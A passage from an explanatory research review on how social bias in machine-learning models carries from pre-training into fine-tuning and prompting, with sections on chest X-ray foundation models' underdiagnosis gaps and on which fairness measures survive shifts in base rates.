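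| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Bias from either pre-training or the fine-tuning data was enough to reproduce much of the pattern, which disappeared only when both sources were missing. The pre-trained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing the word from the fine-tuning data left no examples that could correct this, just as image classifiers kept reacting to a yellow square that never appeared in the target data. A model without pre-training could learn the same bias from a few mentions of the word in the fine-tuning data.

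Steed and colleagues' headline result, that removing an upstream bias achieves little, applies while the fine-tuning data contain the same bias. Removing it could matter a great deal once those data have been cleaned. For the occupation task, they report no results for a model trained on rebalanced data without pre-training, so the bias that remained after rebalancing could have come from either RoBERTa or the wording of the biographies.

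### Upstream corrections that carry over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success correcting bias before the final fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset with a bias-reducing method, then discarded its last layer and fine-tuned the rest on another dataset without any such method.

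For hate speech, the correction in the first step penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim". It measured reliance by how much the prediction changed when the word was deleted. Jin and colleagues then tested the final classifier on about 77,000 artificial sentences containing identity terms. The score in the table is the sum of the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, so a lower score is fairer. The datasets' posts come from the websites Gab and Stormfront.

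| First dataset → final dataset | No first step | First step, no correction | First step with correction | Correction in the final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The first step helped even without a correction, probably because the model saw more labelled examples. The correction added a clear benefit when both datasets came from Gab. When the datasets came from different websites, the extra benefit was small, and for transfer from Stormfront to Gab it was well within the variation between runs. Correcting the bias in the final step worked best throughout.

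Results for other biases were mixed. The share of non-toxic posts in African American English that a toxicity classifier correctly did not flag rose from 78.8% to 81.2%, but correcting the final step directly lowered it. In a task that links pronouns to people, training on biographies widened the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 8.0 to 10.5 points, and the correction reduced it only to 9.3.

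Freezing the corrected layers reduced bias further in the Stormfront → Gab test, but increased it in the other two tests and made all three classifiers less accurate. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and therefore relies on simple, misleading clues.

Steed and colleagues consider these results compatible with their own because Jin and colleagues' first step is a form of fine-tuning. That step also teaches the model to ignore identity terms when making a particular kind of decision, and the next task can reuse what the model learned. SentDebias, by contrast, changes the embeddings without reference to any decision.

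More recent models also retain some of the benefit. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, asked three language models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and trained them to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities. A further penalty kept their answers to neutral questions close to the original. They then fine-tuned each model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, from a description that states the person's sex:

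| Model | Difference between the two answers' probabilities, before and after | Equalized odds gap in income predictions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.61 → 0.09 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.42 → 0.03 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

The stereotype almost disappeared from answers to the direct questions, while the gap in income predictions shrank by only 7% to 11%. Across three datasets and three fairness measures, the fine-tuned models improved in 23 of 27 comparisons. Some of the exceptions were large. On a small credit dataset, for example, Llama's equalized odds gap rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

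Arzaghi and colleagues also froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its features to predict employment. With Llama, the demographic parity gap was 0.084 originally, 0.071 after the upstream correction, and 0.080 when they instead added copies of the training records with the sex reversed. With both changes, it fell to 0.014, and the other two models showed the same pattern. This resembles the toxicity experiment, where the bias disappeared only after both sources were removed. But making both changes had no comparable effect on income predictions or in the fine-tuned models.

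### Fine-tuning on corrected tables

Correcting the downstream data can also reduce bias. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, turned tables about income, credit and criminal defendants into sentences and used them to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared fine-tuning on the original data with fine-tuning on data first modified by one of three established fairness methods. On average, the modified data reduced the demographic parity gap and the gap in true positive rates by about 40% in both models. Accuracy fell by just over 2%.

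The averages include some very different results. On the defendants' records, a method that weakens correlations with race cut GPT-4o-mini's gap in true positive rates from 0.618 to 0.051 with almost no loss of predictive performance. On the income data, another method reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women from 0.168 to 0.017, but the gap in true positive rates rose slightly, from 0.055 to 0.069. The demographic parity gap shrank largely because the model predicted a low income for nearly everyone.

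Tables are probably easier to correct than biographies because sex and race have their own columns and few other columns reveal them, whereas any word in a biography can be a clue. Li and colleagues also did not compare models with different upstream biases, so their experiment does not show how much of the original gap came from pre-training. In 18 comparisons, fine-tuned language models were never significantly fairer than traditional classifiers with fairness corrections.

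### Bias in prompted models

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so there is no downstream training to overwrite an upstream bias. *Bias after Prompting* examined four models that learn by predicting the next word: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. Grammar or meaning makes it clear which person the pronoun refers to in half of the sentences, and the rest are ambiguous.

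Earlier studies had often measured bias in one way before adaptation and in another way afterwards, which can hide a relationship between the two. Here the researchers used one measure throughout. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The overall score is the average size of these differences, in percentage points. For the smaller Llama model, the scores were:

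| | Clear sentences | Ambiguous sentences | All sentences | Correlation with unprompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 27.7 | 46.0 | 36.9 | – |
| Instruction only | 7.3 | 48.7 | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Instruction and three examples | 5.6 | 45.9 | 25.7 | 0.97 |

The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model. In a separate question-answering test, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

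Prompting can change the amount of bias even when the correlation is high. If the bias halved for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In the table, prompting removed about three-quarters of the bias on clear sentences and almost none on ambiguous ones, while the occupations kept nearly the same order. For a user, the reduction on clear sentences may matter as much as the correlation.

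#### Prompts that try to reduce bias

The choice of examples also affected the amount of bias. With 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, mostly about the occupations with the worst bias, Llama's overall score fell from 27.8 to 15.1. On clear sentences, the bias often reversed direction. The correlation with the unprompted model was still 0.91.

*Bias after Prompting* also compared prompts designed to reduce bias. These are the results for the same Llama model, with accuracy measured on clear sentences:

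| Prompt | Bias score | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 27.8 | 94.9% | 0.98 |
| Instruction with a request to avoid bias | 25.8 | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| Explain possible stereotypes before answering | 29.0 | 94.0% | 0.97 |
| Answer first with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 5.7 | 90.3% | 0.69 |
| State that most people in an occupation defy its stereotype | 9.3 | 96.0% | −0.47 |
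| State that all of them do | 18.1 | 87.9% | −0.62 |

Asking the model to avoid bias or think about stereotypes hardly helped. Placeholders worked well in this model, but the correlation remained between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three. The false statements about occupations turned the correlation negative, so the model had partly adopted the opposite stereotypes. This did not happen in Falcon, where the correlation was 0.87.

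The test data can make prompting look fairer than it is in use. Li and colleagues tested prompted GPT-4o-mini on the income data with two kinds of sample, one with equal numbers of high and low earners in each group and one with the natural proportions. The average demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.074 in the balanced sample and 0.162 in the natural one. They conclude that balanced tests exaggerate fairness. But the gap in true positive rates was about the same in both (0.093 and 0.089), so much of the difference in the demographic parity gap may come from equalising the base rates.

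#### Why the two studies can both be right

Steed and colleagues found that upstream bias had little effect after fine-tuning, but *Bias after Prompting* found strong correlations with upstream bias after prompting. Fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of new examples, from which it can learn or unlearn a bias. A prompted model keeps the same weights and answers much the same question in a different format, so some correlation is to be expected.

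The studies also answer different questions. Steed and colleagues removed the upstream bias and checked whether the downstream bias changed. *Bias after Prompting* reports correlations and explicitly makes no claim about causes. If Steed and colleagues had stopped at their own correlations of 0.43 and 0.59, they too could have reported that bias transfers. An equivalent experiment for prompting would give the same prompts to two versions of a model, one with the stereotype and one without.

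Other differences make it hard to say how much the choice between fine-tuning and prompting matters. RoBERTa is far smaller than the prompted models and was trained to predict missing words rather than the next word. Steed and colleagues also used different measures of bias before and after fine-tuning, which tends to lower the correlation between the two. A fair comparison would fine-tune and prompt the same model and measure its bias the same way each time.

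### The stage of training at which biases appear

Before release, developers usually fine-tune a language model to follow instructions, so even a model that users only prompt has had some fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by training OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination.

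They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning. In a test for anchoring, for instance, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, and the score measures how much its answer changes if the question first mentions an irrelevant figure such as 74%. Stereotyping is one of the 32, but most of the others don't concern groups of people.

Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pre-training, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Pre-training therefore mattered more, but even the pre-training groups overlapped heavily. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

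OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pre-training data, so the experiment does not isolate the data's effect on the biases. Itzhak and colleagues also trained small added modules instead of all the weights, which could exaggerate the influence of pre-training, although the Llama and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned. The result is at most indirect evidence about social biases.

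In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that the answer depends on how stable a bias is. They asked OLMo 3, a newer model with public versions from each stage of training, to make thousands of arbitrary choices. After instruction tuning, it always named the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and usually chose it in other contexts, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. It also favoured 42 when asked for a random number, but rarely chose it for a raffle ticket.

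Preferences that persisted after such rewording appeared on 9.8% of questions after pre-training and 12.6% at the end of training. Those that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions. These preferences involve neither stereotypes nor wrong labels. Some may be closer to class skew, if the training text mentions monarchs more than any other butterfly.

Studies of social bias in OLMo 3 disagree about how much later training matters, partly because they measure different things. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that the internal units associated with social bias stay in much the same layers throughout later training, and infers that the model acquires these biases mainly in pre-training. But a model's behaviour can change even if these units stay where they are. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026),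 each later stage made the model more likely to assume that a person in a story was a woman. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), age bias in hiring decisions worsened during instruction tuning and hardly changed afterwards.

Biases can also develop at different times within pre-training. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9b, a research model, on WinoBias sentences. They asked the model for the gender of one person in each sentence, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as options. After about 80,000 training steps, the model became more accurate and more confident when the correct answer was "male" than when it was "female".

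Stopping training at that point would have reduced the difference between the two answers from 0.73 to 0.05 on the researchers' measure of confidence and correctness, but it would also have lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7%. Stopping early could also leave other biases in place, and a model can score well on this measure by being equally unsure about both genders. Patel and colleagues describe early stopping as a workaround that does not truly remove the bias.

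The bias in Pythia may come more from a general tilt towards the word "male", which is closer to class skew, than from occupational stereotypes. Patel and colleagues found the difference even in sentences where people matched the stereotypes of their occupations, so a model relying on stereotypes would have answered correctly for both genders. When the sentence did not specify a gender, Pythia-6.9b also chose one more readily than a much smaller Pythia model and favoured "male", as a model with such a tilt would. Weakening the link between particular occupations and genders might therefore leave much of the bias in place.

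## Chest X-ray foundation models: missed diagnoses by patient group

CheXzero, which Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, diagnoses chest X-rays by comparing them with short phrases that users supply as prompts. Medical researchers call it a foundation model, meaning a pre-trained model intended for many tasks. It learns from radiologists' reports instead of diagnostic labels, but the reports can contain the same mistakes as labels.

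### How reports act as labels

Tiu and colleagues started with OpenAI's CLIP and trained it further on 377,110 chest X-rays from MIMIC, a dataset from a Boston hospital. They closely followed CLIP's training method, but paired each image with the "impression" section of its report, where the radiologist summarises the findings, instead of a web caption.

To test for a disease, the user compares the image with a positive and a negative prompt, such as "consolidation" and "no consolidation". CLIP's formula, with these two prompts as the only classes, then gives the probability of disease. With a separate pair of prompts for each disease, the model can find several diseases in one image. Tiu and colleagues used labelled X-rays to choose the probability above which the model reports each disease, so the complete system still needs some labels. On five conditions in a Stanford test set, they found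 no statistically significant difference between its average performance and that of three radiologists.

The wording of a report acts much like a label. If a radiologist overlooks early pneumonia and describes the lungs as clear, training moves the image's features towards those of text describing healthy lungs. If radiologists miss pneumonia more often in women, the reports contain group-dependent label error. Tiu and colleagues warn that the model cannot be expected to detect a disease that the reports never mention, and may fail to recognise one by name if radiologists usually describe it in other words.

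### Missed diagnoses in five datasets

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero on X-rays from three countries. The reference labels, against which they judged its answers, came from different sources:

| Dataset | Location | Images | Source of reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | Software that reads reports |
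| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | Software that reads reports |
| CheXpert test set | Stanford | 666 | Radiologists |
| PadChest, manually labelled part | Alicante, Spain | 39,053 | Physicians |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 5,323 | Radiologists |

Underdiagnosis here means calling a sick person healthy. For a particular disease, the underdiagnosis rate is the false negative rate. For the label "no finding", where a positive prediction means "healthy", it is the false positive rate. Yang and colleagues set the threshold to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data.

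On MIMIC, CheXzero underdiagnosed women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more often, and some combinations of these groups, such as Black women, more often still. Underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. CheXzero was pre-trained on MIMIC, so this was not a test on new patients, but similar gaps appeared on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr. A second vision-language model gave similar results.

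The PadChest test covered 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The gap between men and women in the share of cases missed exceeded five percentage points for 31 of these findings and reached 24.1 points for multiple nodules. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 findings. For tracheostomy tubes it was 100 points, so the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images showed such a tube, so one of the age groups may have had very few cases.

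#### Comparison with radiologists

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on the CheXpert test set for three findings: an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and lung opacity. The model's overall accuracy was comparable to or better than the radiologists', with an AUC between 0.917 and 0.938, but its fairness gaps were larger for all three findings.

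The size of the difference is uncertain. About 5% of the images in the full CheXpert dataset are of Black patients. If the test set has the same mix, it contains only about 36 such images, and fewer with any one finding. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images. Adding resamples lowers such p-values without adding any patients. Yang and colleagues also averaged the three radiologists' results, which can hide individual gaps that run in opposite directions. Other radiologists supplied the reference labels, so any cases that radiologists tend to miss would make the human readers look fairer than they are.

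#### What errors in the reference labels would do

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that software used to extract labels from reports can mishandle negation and expressions of doubt. For example, it can turn "No sign of pneumonia" into a positive label for pneumonia.

Errors of this kind can create an apparent fairness gap even if they are equally common in every group. Suppose the software wrongly records a finding for 2% of healthy people. Among 1,000 young patients, of whom 200 are sick, it records a finding for 16 of the 800 healthy ones. A perfect model calls those 16 healthy, but the audit counts them as missed diagnoses, so the underdiagnosis rate is 16/216 = 7.4%. Among 1,000 older patients, of whom 700 are sick, the rate is 6/706 = 0.8%, so the model appears to underdiagnose young patients more often.

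Radiologists' own errors can instead hide a gap. On MIMIC, the reference labels come from the same collection of reports that CheXzero was trained on, so a model that repeats the reports' mistakes would pass the audit, like the copying model described earlier. The measured gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the true one.

### A shared threshold can produce the gap

Yang and colleagues found that groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis (reports of disease in healthy people). This pattern can arise when a model ranks patients equally well in every group but gives one group lower scores overall.

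Differences in base rates can cause such a shift without any mistake in the model or the labels. Suppose a disease looks the same in two groups but is twice as common in group A. If the image reveals the group, an accurate model gives a member of group B a lower probability for the same signs in the lungs. The table shows the result when everyone with a probability above 0.29 gets a positive diagnosis:

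| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False negative rate | 11% | 23% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 11% |

The example assumes that the image evidence, in log-odds, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 for sick people and −2 for healthy people. The model misses twice as many sick people in group B, although it separates sick from healthy equally well in both groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made the general point in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that unequal error rates at a single threshold are to be expected when groups differ in age and disease rates.

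There is strong evidence that this happens in practice for race. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 simple classifiers on the frozen features of nine public image models and tested them in two US hospitals. Within each hospital, no classifier's AUC differed statistically significantly between races. But the false positive rate at the shared threshold differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases.

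CheXzero was not among the models they tested, but its scores would make it sensitive to this problem. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found that CheXzero's probabilities were all close to 0.5, so a slight shift in one group's scores can move many patients across the threshold. Sourget and colleagues also compared six vision-language models by AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The gaps by sex and race were mostly small, but those by age remained, so a different threshold may not be enough to help younger patients.

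Moving the threshold also has a drawback. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) left an ordinary classifier's scores unchanged and lowered its thresholds for rare findings. On MIMIC, the share of cases missed in the worst-affected racial group fell from 94.5% to 88.0%, while the number of rare findings reported per 100 examinations rose from 6.4 to 19.3.

### Features that reveal age, sex and race

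Yang and colleagues suggest another cause: CheXzero's features contain demographic information that influences its diagnoses. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to predict patients' sex, age and race. On 480 MIMIC images balanced across these attributes, its AUC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and little better than chance on race. The comparison favours the model because the classifier was given training examples for this task and the radiologists were not.

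The model may not use this information to diagnose disease, even though it encodes it. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, built classifiers on different layers of Rad-DINO, another pre-trained X-ray model. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 compared with about 0.95 for the late layers, yet classifiers built on the early layers had some of the largest performance gaps between groups.

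Removing demographic information from a model's features tests more directly whether that information contributes to gaps in underdiagnosis. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased from three models' features everything a linear classifier could use to identify sex, race and age, and the gaps between age groups shrank. Demographic information may therefore contribute to the age gaps, although erasing age can also remove signs of diseases that become more common with age.

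### A 2023 comparison of two models' features

An earlier study, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), linked demographic differences in a model's features to unequal performance. The model was proprietary and available only through an online interface, which gave users the features for each image but no access to the weights.

They compared the proprietary model with DenseNet-121, a standard image network. They passed the same CheXpert images through both models and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which each model's features varied most. They then tested whether the distributions along the first three directions, which mainly captured disease, differed between men and women and between each pair of three racial groups. The differences were significant in 10 of 12 tests for the proprietary model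 and 4 of 12 for DenseNet-121. They had resampled the images to balance race, age and disease, so differences in base rates should not explain this result.

Three classifiers trained on the proprietary model's features performed worse than DenseNet overall and less evenly across groups. For "no finding", their performance on women was 6.8% to 7.8% below their average across all groups. For pleural effusion, their performance on Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below average. Performance was measured as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at one shared threshold, but disparities in AUC were also larger than DenseNet's. A shared threshold is therefore unlikely to fully explain this model's disparities. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this model.

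The two models differed in several ways:

| | Proprietary model | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Natural images, then over 800,000 chest X-rays, more than 700,000 of them from India | Natural images |
| Upstream X-ray labels | Normal or abnormal, extracted from reports by software | None |
| Adaptation to CheXpert | New classifier on frozen features | Fine-tuning |

The larger gaps could come from the mix of patients, errors in the report-derived labels, or freezing the features. Glocker and colleagues say they could not establish the origin of the bias, and that freezing may explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning the proprietary model would have helped separate these causes, but that requires access to its weights.

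### Comparisons that vary the pre-training

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a DenseNet trained on diagnostic labels. On MIMIC, the two performed similarly overall and CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets. The models differ in architecture, pre-training and use of labels, so the comparison cannot show which of these affected the gaps.

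Lotfinia and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of pre-training by pre-training 22 models themselves. They trained some on images alone, some on diagnostic labels and some on reports. Some of the training sets had equal numbers of patients from each race. For four models, they removed demographic terms from the reports or added a sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age. In classifiers built on all these models, racial groups still differed in false positive rates at the shared threshold, but not significantly in AUC. The same was true of a network with random weights.

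This result shows that pre-training is not necessary for the racial gap in error rates. The gap may come from the downstream labels, which were of the same kind for all the classifiers. But the experiment did not introduce wrong diagnoses into one group's reports, so whether such errors would carry over to the classifiers remains unknown. A zero-shot predictor such as CheXzero has no downstream classifier, so its gap must have another cause, though the base rates in its training reports may have a similar effect.

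#### With and without transfer

For a different medical task, Salmani and Lewis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, compared the same network with and without pre-training. The network, VGG16, had to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. One version came pre-trained on ImageNet, and they retrained only its last three layers. They trained the other from scratch. The gaps are the differences in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points:

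| | Overall accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 92.3% | 0.95 | 5.25 |
| Trained from scratch | 91.7% | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The difference in the age gap was statistically significant across ten training runs, but all the runs used the same 200 people, spread over six age groups, so the significance test is weak evidence of how the models would perform on other patients. The networks also differed in both pre-training and freezing, since the pre-trained network kept most of its layers frozen while the other could adjust all of them. A third version, pre-trained and then fully fine-tuned, would have separated the effect of ImageNet from the effect of freezing. In Tan and colleagues' comparison on seven datasets, ImageNet pre-training did not harm the worst-performing group.

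#### Fine-tuning on balanced data

If the gap comes from an association the model has already learned, fine-tuning on balanced data might remove it, as it did for Wang and Russakovsky's photographs. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in MIMIC. The researchers fine-tuned every layer on up to 15,000 further MIMIC images, with equal numbers from each group and equal shares of positive labels. They then tested the networks on CheXpert and NIH.

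With balancing, the equalized odds gap grew in five of eight comparisons, shrank in two and did not change in one. For DenseNet-121, for example, the gap between younger and older patients on CheXpert rose from 0.048 to 0.052. Every change was smaller than the variation between runs, so the X-ray results show that balancing did not help much, but they do not show that it did harm. The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger for a small set of skin images, where the gap between light and dark skin rose from 0.113 to 0.141 in one network and from 0.101 to 0.121 in another.

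Yan and colleagues conclude that balancing alone cannot undo strong associations a model has already learned. Their method, SWiFT, estimates how much each weight contributes to the fairness gap and to accuracy. It then makes larger changes to the weights that mainly affect the gap, and resets some of those in the last layer. This cut the age gap on CheXpert from 0.051 to 0.025 in ResNet-50, but only from 0.048 to 0.042 in DenseNet-121.

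Balancing may also have had a weak effect because fine-tuning lasted only a tenth as long as the original training, or because balancing the numbers does not correct wrong labels. Another possible reason is that the test images came from other hospitals, where a correction that works on MIMIC can fail because the patient population is different.

### Which explanations remain open

Biased reports remain a possible cause. In Jones and Glocker's mislabelling experiment, the harm was significant only where a classifier could identify the group with an AUC of at least 0.9. When the groups were defined by sex in MIMIC, performance fell even for the group with correct labels, perhaps because the model had learned a separate rule for each group from less data. Classifiers can easily identify sex from a chest X-ray, and Gupta and colleagues' results show that a suitable classifier can identify race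 almost as well. Errors in the reports could therefore affect groups defined by either sex or race. To test this, researchers would need to pre-train two models on the same images, altering the diagnoses in one group's reports for only one of the models.

A shortage of patients from a group explains less of the gaps in missed diagnoses. Women had more missed diagnoses than men, even though they make up 48% of the MIMIC images. Patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 each account for about 15% of the images, yet their underdiagnosis rates differed widely. In Lotfinia and colleagues' experiment, balancing the races in the pre-training data did not remove the racial gap. A shortage could still matter for particular diseases, because a large group can have few cases of a given condition. It could also matter for the proprietary model, whose X-rays came mostly from one country.

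Differences in how disease looks are most plausible as an explanation for the age gaps, which remain even under AUC. Young patients may have milder or different diseases. The "no finding" label makes this hard to check because it combines all diseases. If young patients more often have the findings that are hardest to see, the model will miss disease in them more often, even if it detects each finding equally well at every age.

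An unsuitable threshold is the best-supported explanation for the racial gap in missed diagnoses within a hospital. A hospital can test this explanation on its own patients by choosing a separate threshold for each group so that their false positive rates match. If the gap disappears, the shared threshold was responsible. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be the features, the disease itself or the reference labels. Checking the labels for a sample of patients against CT scans would help identify labeling errors.

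## Income and employment data: fairness when base rates change

An unchanged model can become unfair when the outcome it predicts becomes more common in one group. Researchers often study this with census records of income and employment, which they can resample to set how common an outcome is in each group. They can also compare real differences between states and years.

### How the base rate affects acceptance

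The people a model accepts in a group are the positives it recognises and the negatives it mistakes for positives. If the base rate is π, positives make up a share π of the group and the model accepts a fraction TPR of them, the true positive rate. Negatives make up 1 − π, and the model accepts a fraction FPR of them, the false positive rate. Therefore

acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

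The acceptance rate equals FPR + π × (TPR − FPR), where π is the base rate, so each extra percentage point in the base rate adds TPR − FPR percentage points to the acceptance rate.

Suppose a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, and the base rate then rises in group B only:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
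| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 63% | 80% |

At first the model's results are the same for both groups on every measure. After the change, equalized odds still holds, but the acceptance rates differ by 12 percentage points, which violates demographic parity. Positive predictions are also more reliable in group B, where 80% of accepted people are truly positive, compared with 63% in group A.

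### Which fairness measures survive

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that equalized odds still holds when the proportions of positives and negatives change within each group. They assume that the distribution of features stays the same among each group's positives and among its negatives. In symbols, P(Y | A) may change, but P(X | Y, A) stays the same.

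A fixed model's score depends only on a person's features and group. If the positives in a group have the same distribution of features as before, they also have the same distribution of scores, so the same share of them exceeds the threshold and the true positive rate is unchanged. The same argument applies to the negatives and the false positive rate. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) had already noted this property of equalized odds.

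Existing unfairness also remains when only the base rates change. A model that recognises 80% of positives in one group and 70% in the other will keep that ten-point gap. If a team with reliable labels and a large sample finds a different gap in the new population, something other than the base rates must have changed.

The theorem applies only while the model and its thresholds stay fixed. In the earlier X-ray example, a shared threshold led to more missed cases in the group with less disease because the model had learned each group's base rate in training. Retraining on the new population could have the same effect here.

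For demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that satisfies it before the change still satisfies it afterwards only if

(change in A's base rate) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR_B − FPR_B).

In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so the condition holds only if both base rates change by the same number of points. If it were 0.3 in group B, that group's base rate would have to change twice as much as group A's. A model that accepts positives and negatives at the same rate meets the condition however the base rates change, but its predictions are useless.

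A remark in the paper suggests that parity also survives if both base rates change in the same proportion, but this does not follow from the theorem. Suppose the base rates are 20% in A and 40% in B, the true positive rates are 82% and 70%, and the false positive rates are 22% and 10%. The model accepts 34% of each group. If both base rates double, it accepts 46% of A and 58% of B.

Equal predictive value is also fragile. The odds that an accepted person is truly positive are

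π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

In the example, TPR / FPR is 4 in both groups, so after the change the odds that a positive prediction is correct are 1.7 in group A and 4 in group B. Predictive values that start equal stay equal only if the base-rate odds, π / (1 − π), change by the same factor in both groups.

In Asiaee and Aryan's tests on synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every shift size, while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to over 0.2. They consider equalized odds attractive where teams expect base rates to change. But a team that must satisfy demographic parity for legal reasons cannot base its choice of measure on stability.

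### Why the base rate changed

The theorem's assumption can fail even if only the base rate appears to have changed. If Group B's base rate rises because more of its members now do jobs that already paid over $50,000, high earners may well have much the same features as before.

It might also rise because pay went up and people in the same jobs crossed the $50,000 line. If the model uses occupation, education and working hours, its inputs have not changed, so it still accepts the same 38 of every 100 people. Suppose 20 former negatives cross the line, and the model was already accepting ten of them by mistake. There are now 50 positives, of whom it accepts 34, and 50 negatives, of whom it accepts four:

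| Group B | Before | More people in well-paid jobs | Higher pay for the same jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 50% | 38% |

If nothing changes in group A, demographic parity still holds after the pay rise but equalized odds does not, which is the reverse of the theorem's result. The base rate rises to 50% in both cases, so a team needs to know why it rose before deciding which measure will still hold.

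Chen and colleagues found that in US census data, inputs such as race, type of employer and working hours differed far more between states than the income label did. Within states between 2014 and 2018, the label changed more than any input, so they treat the change over time as approximately a change in base rates. However, a general pay rise could produce a similar pattern, because it changes who earns over $50,000 without changing anyone's job or hours.

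### Limits on how unfair a model can become

A team may not know the new base rates but may be able to say how far they could plausibly move. For this situation, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the demographic parity gap. With two groups, it is

target gap ≤ source gap + B_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + B_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|,

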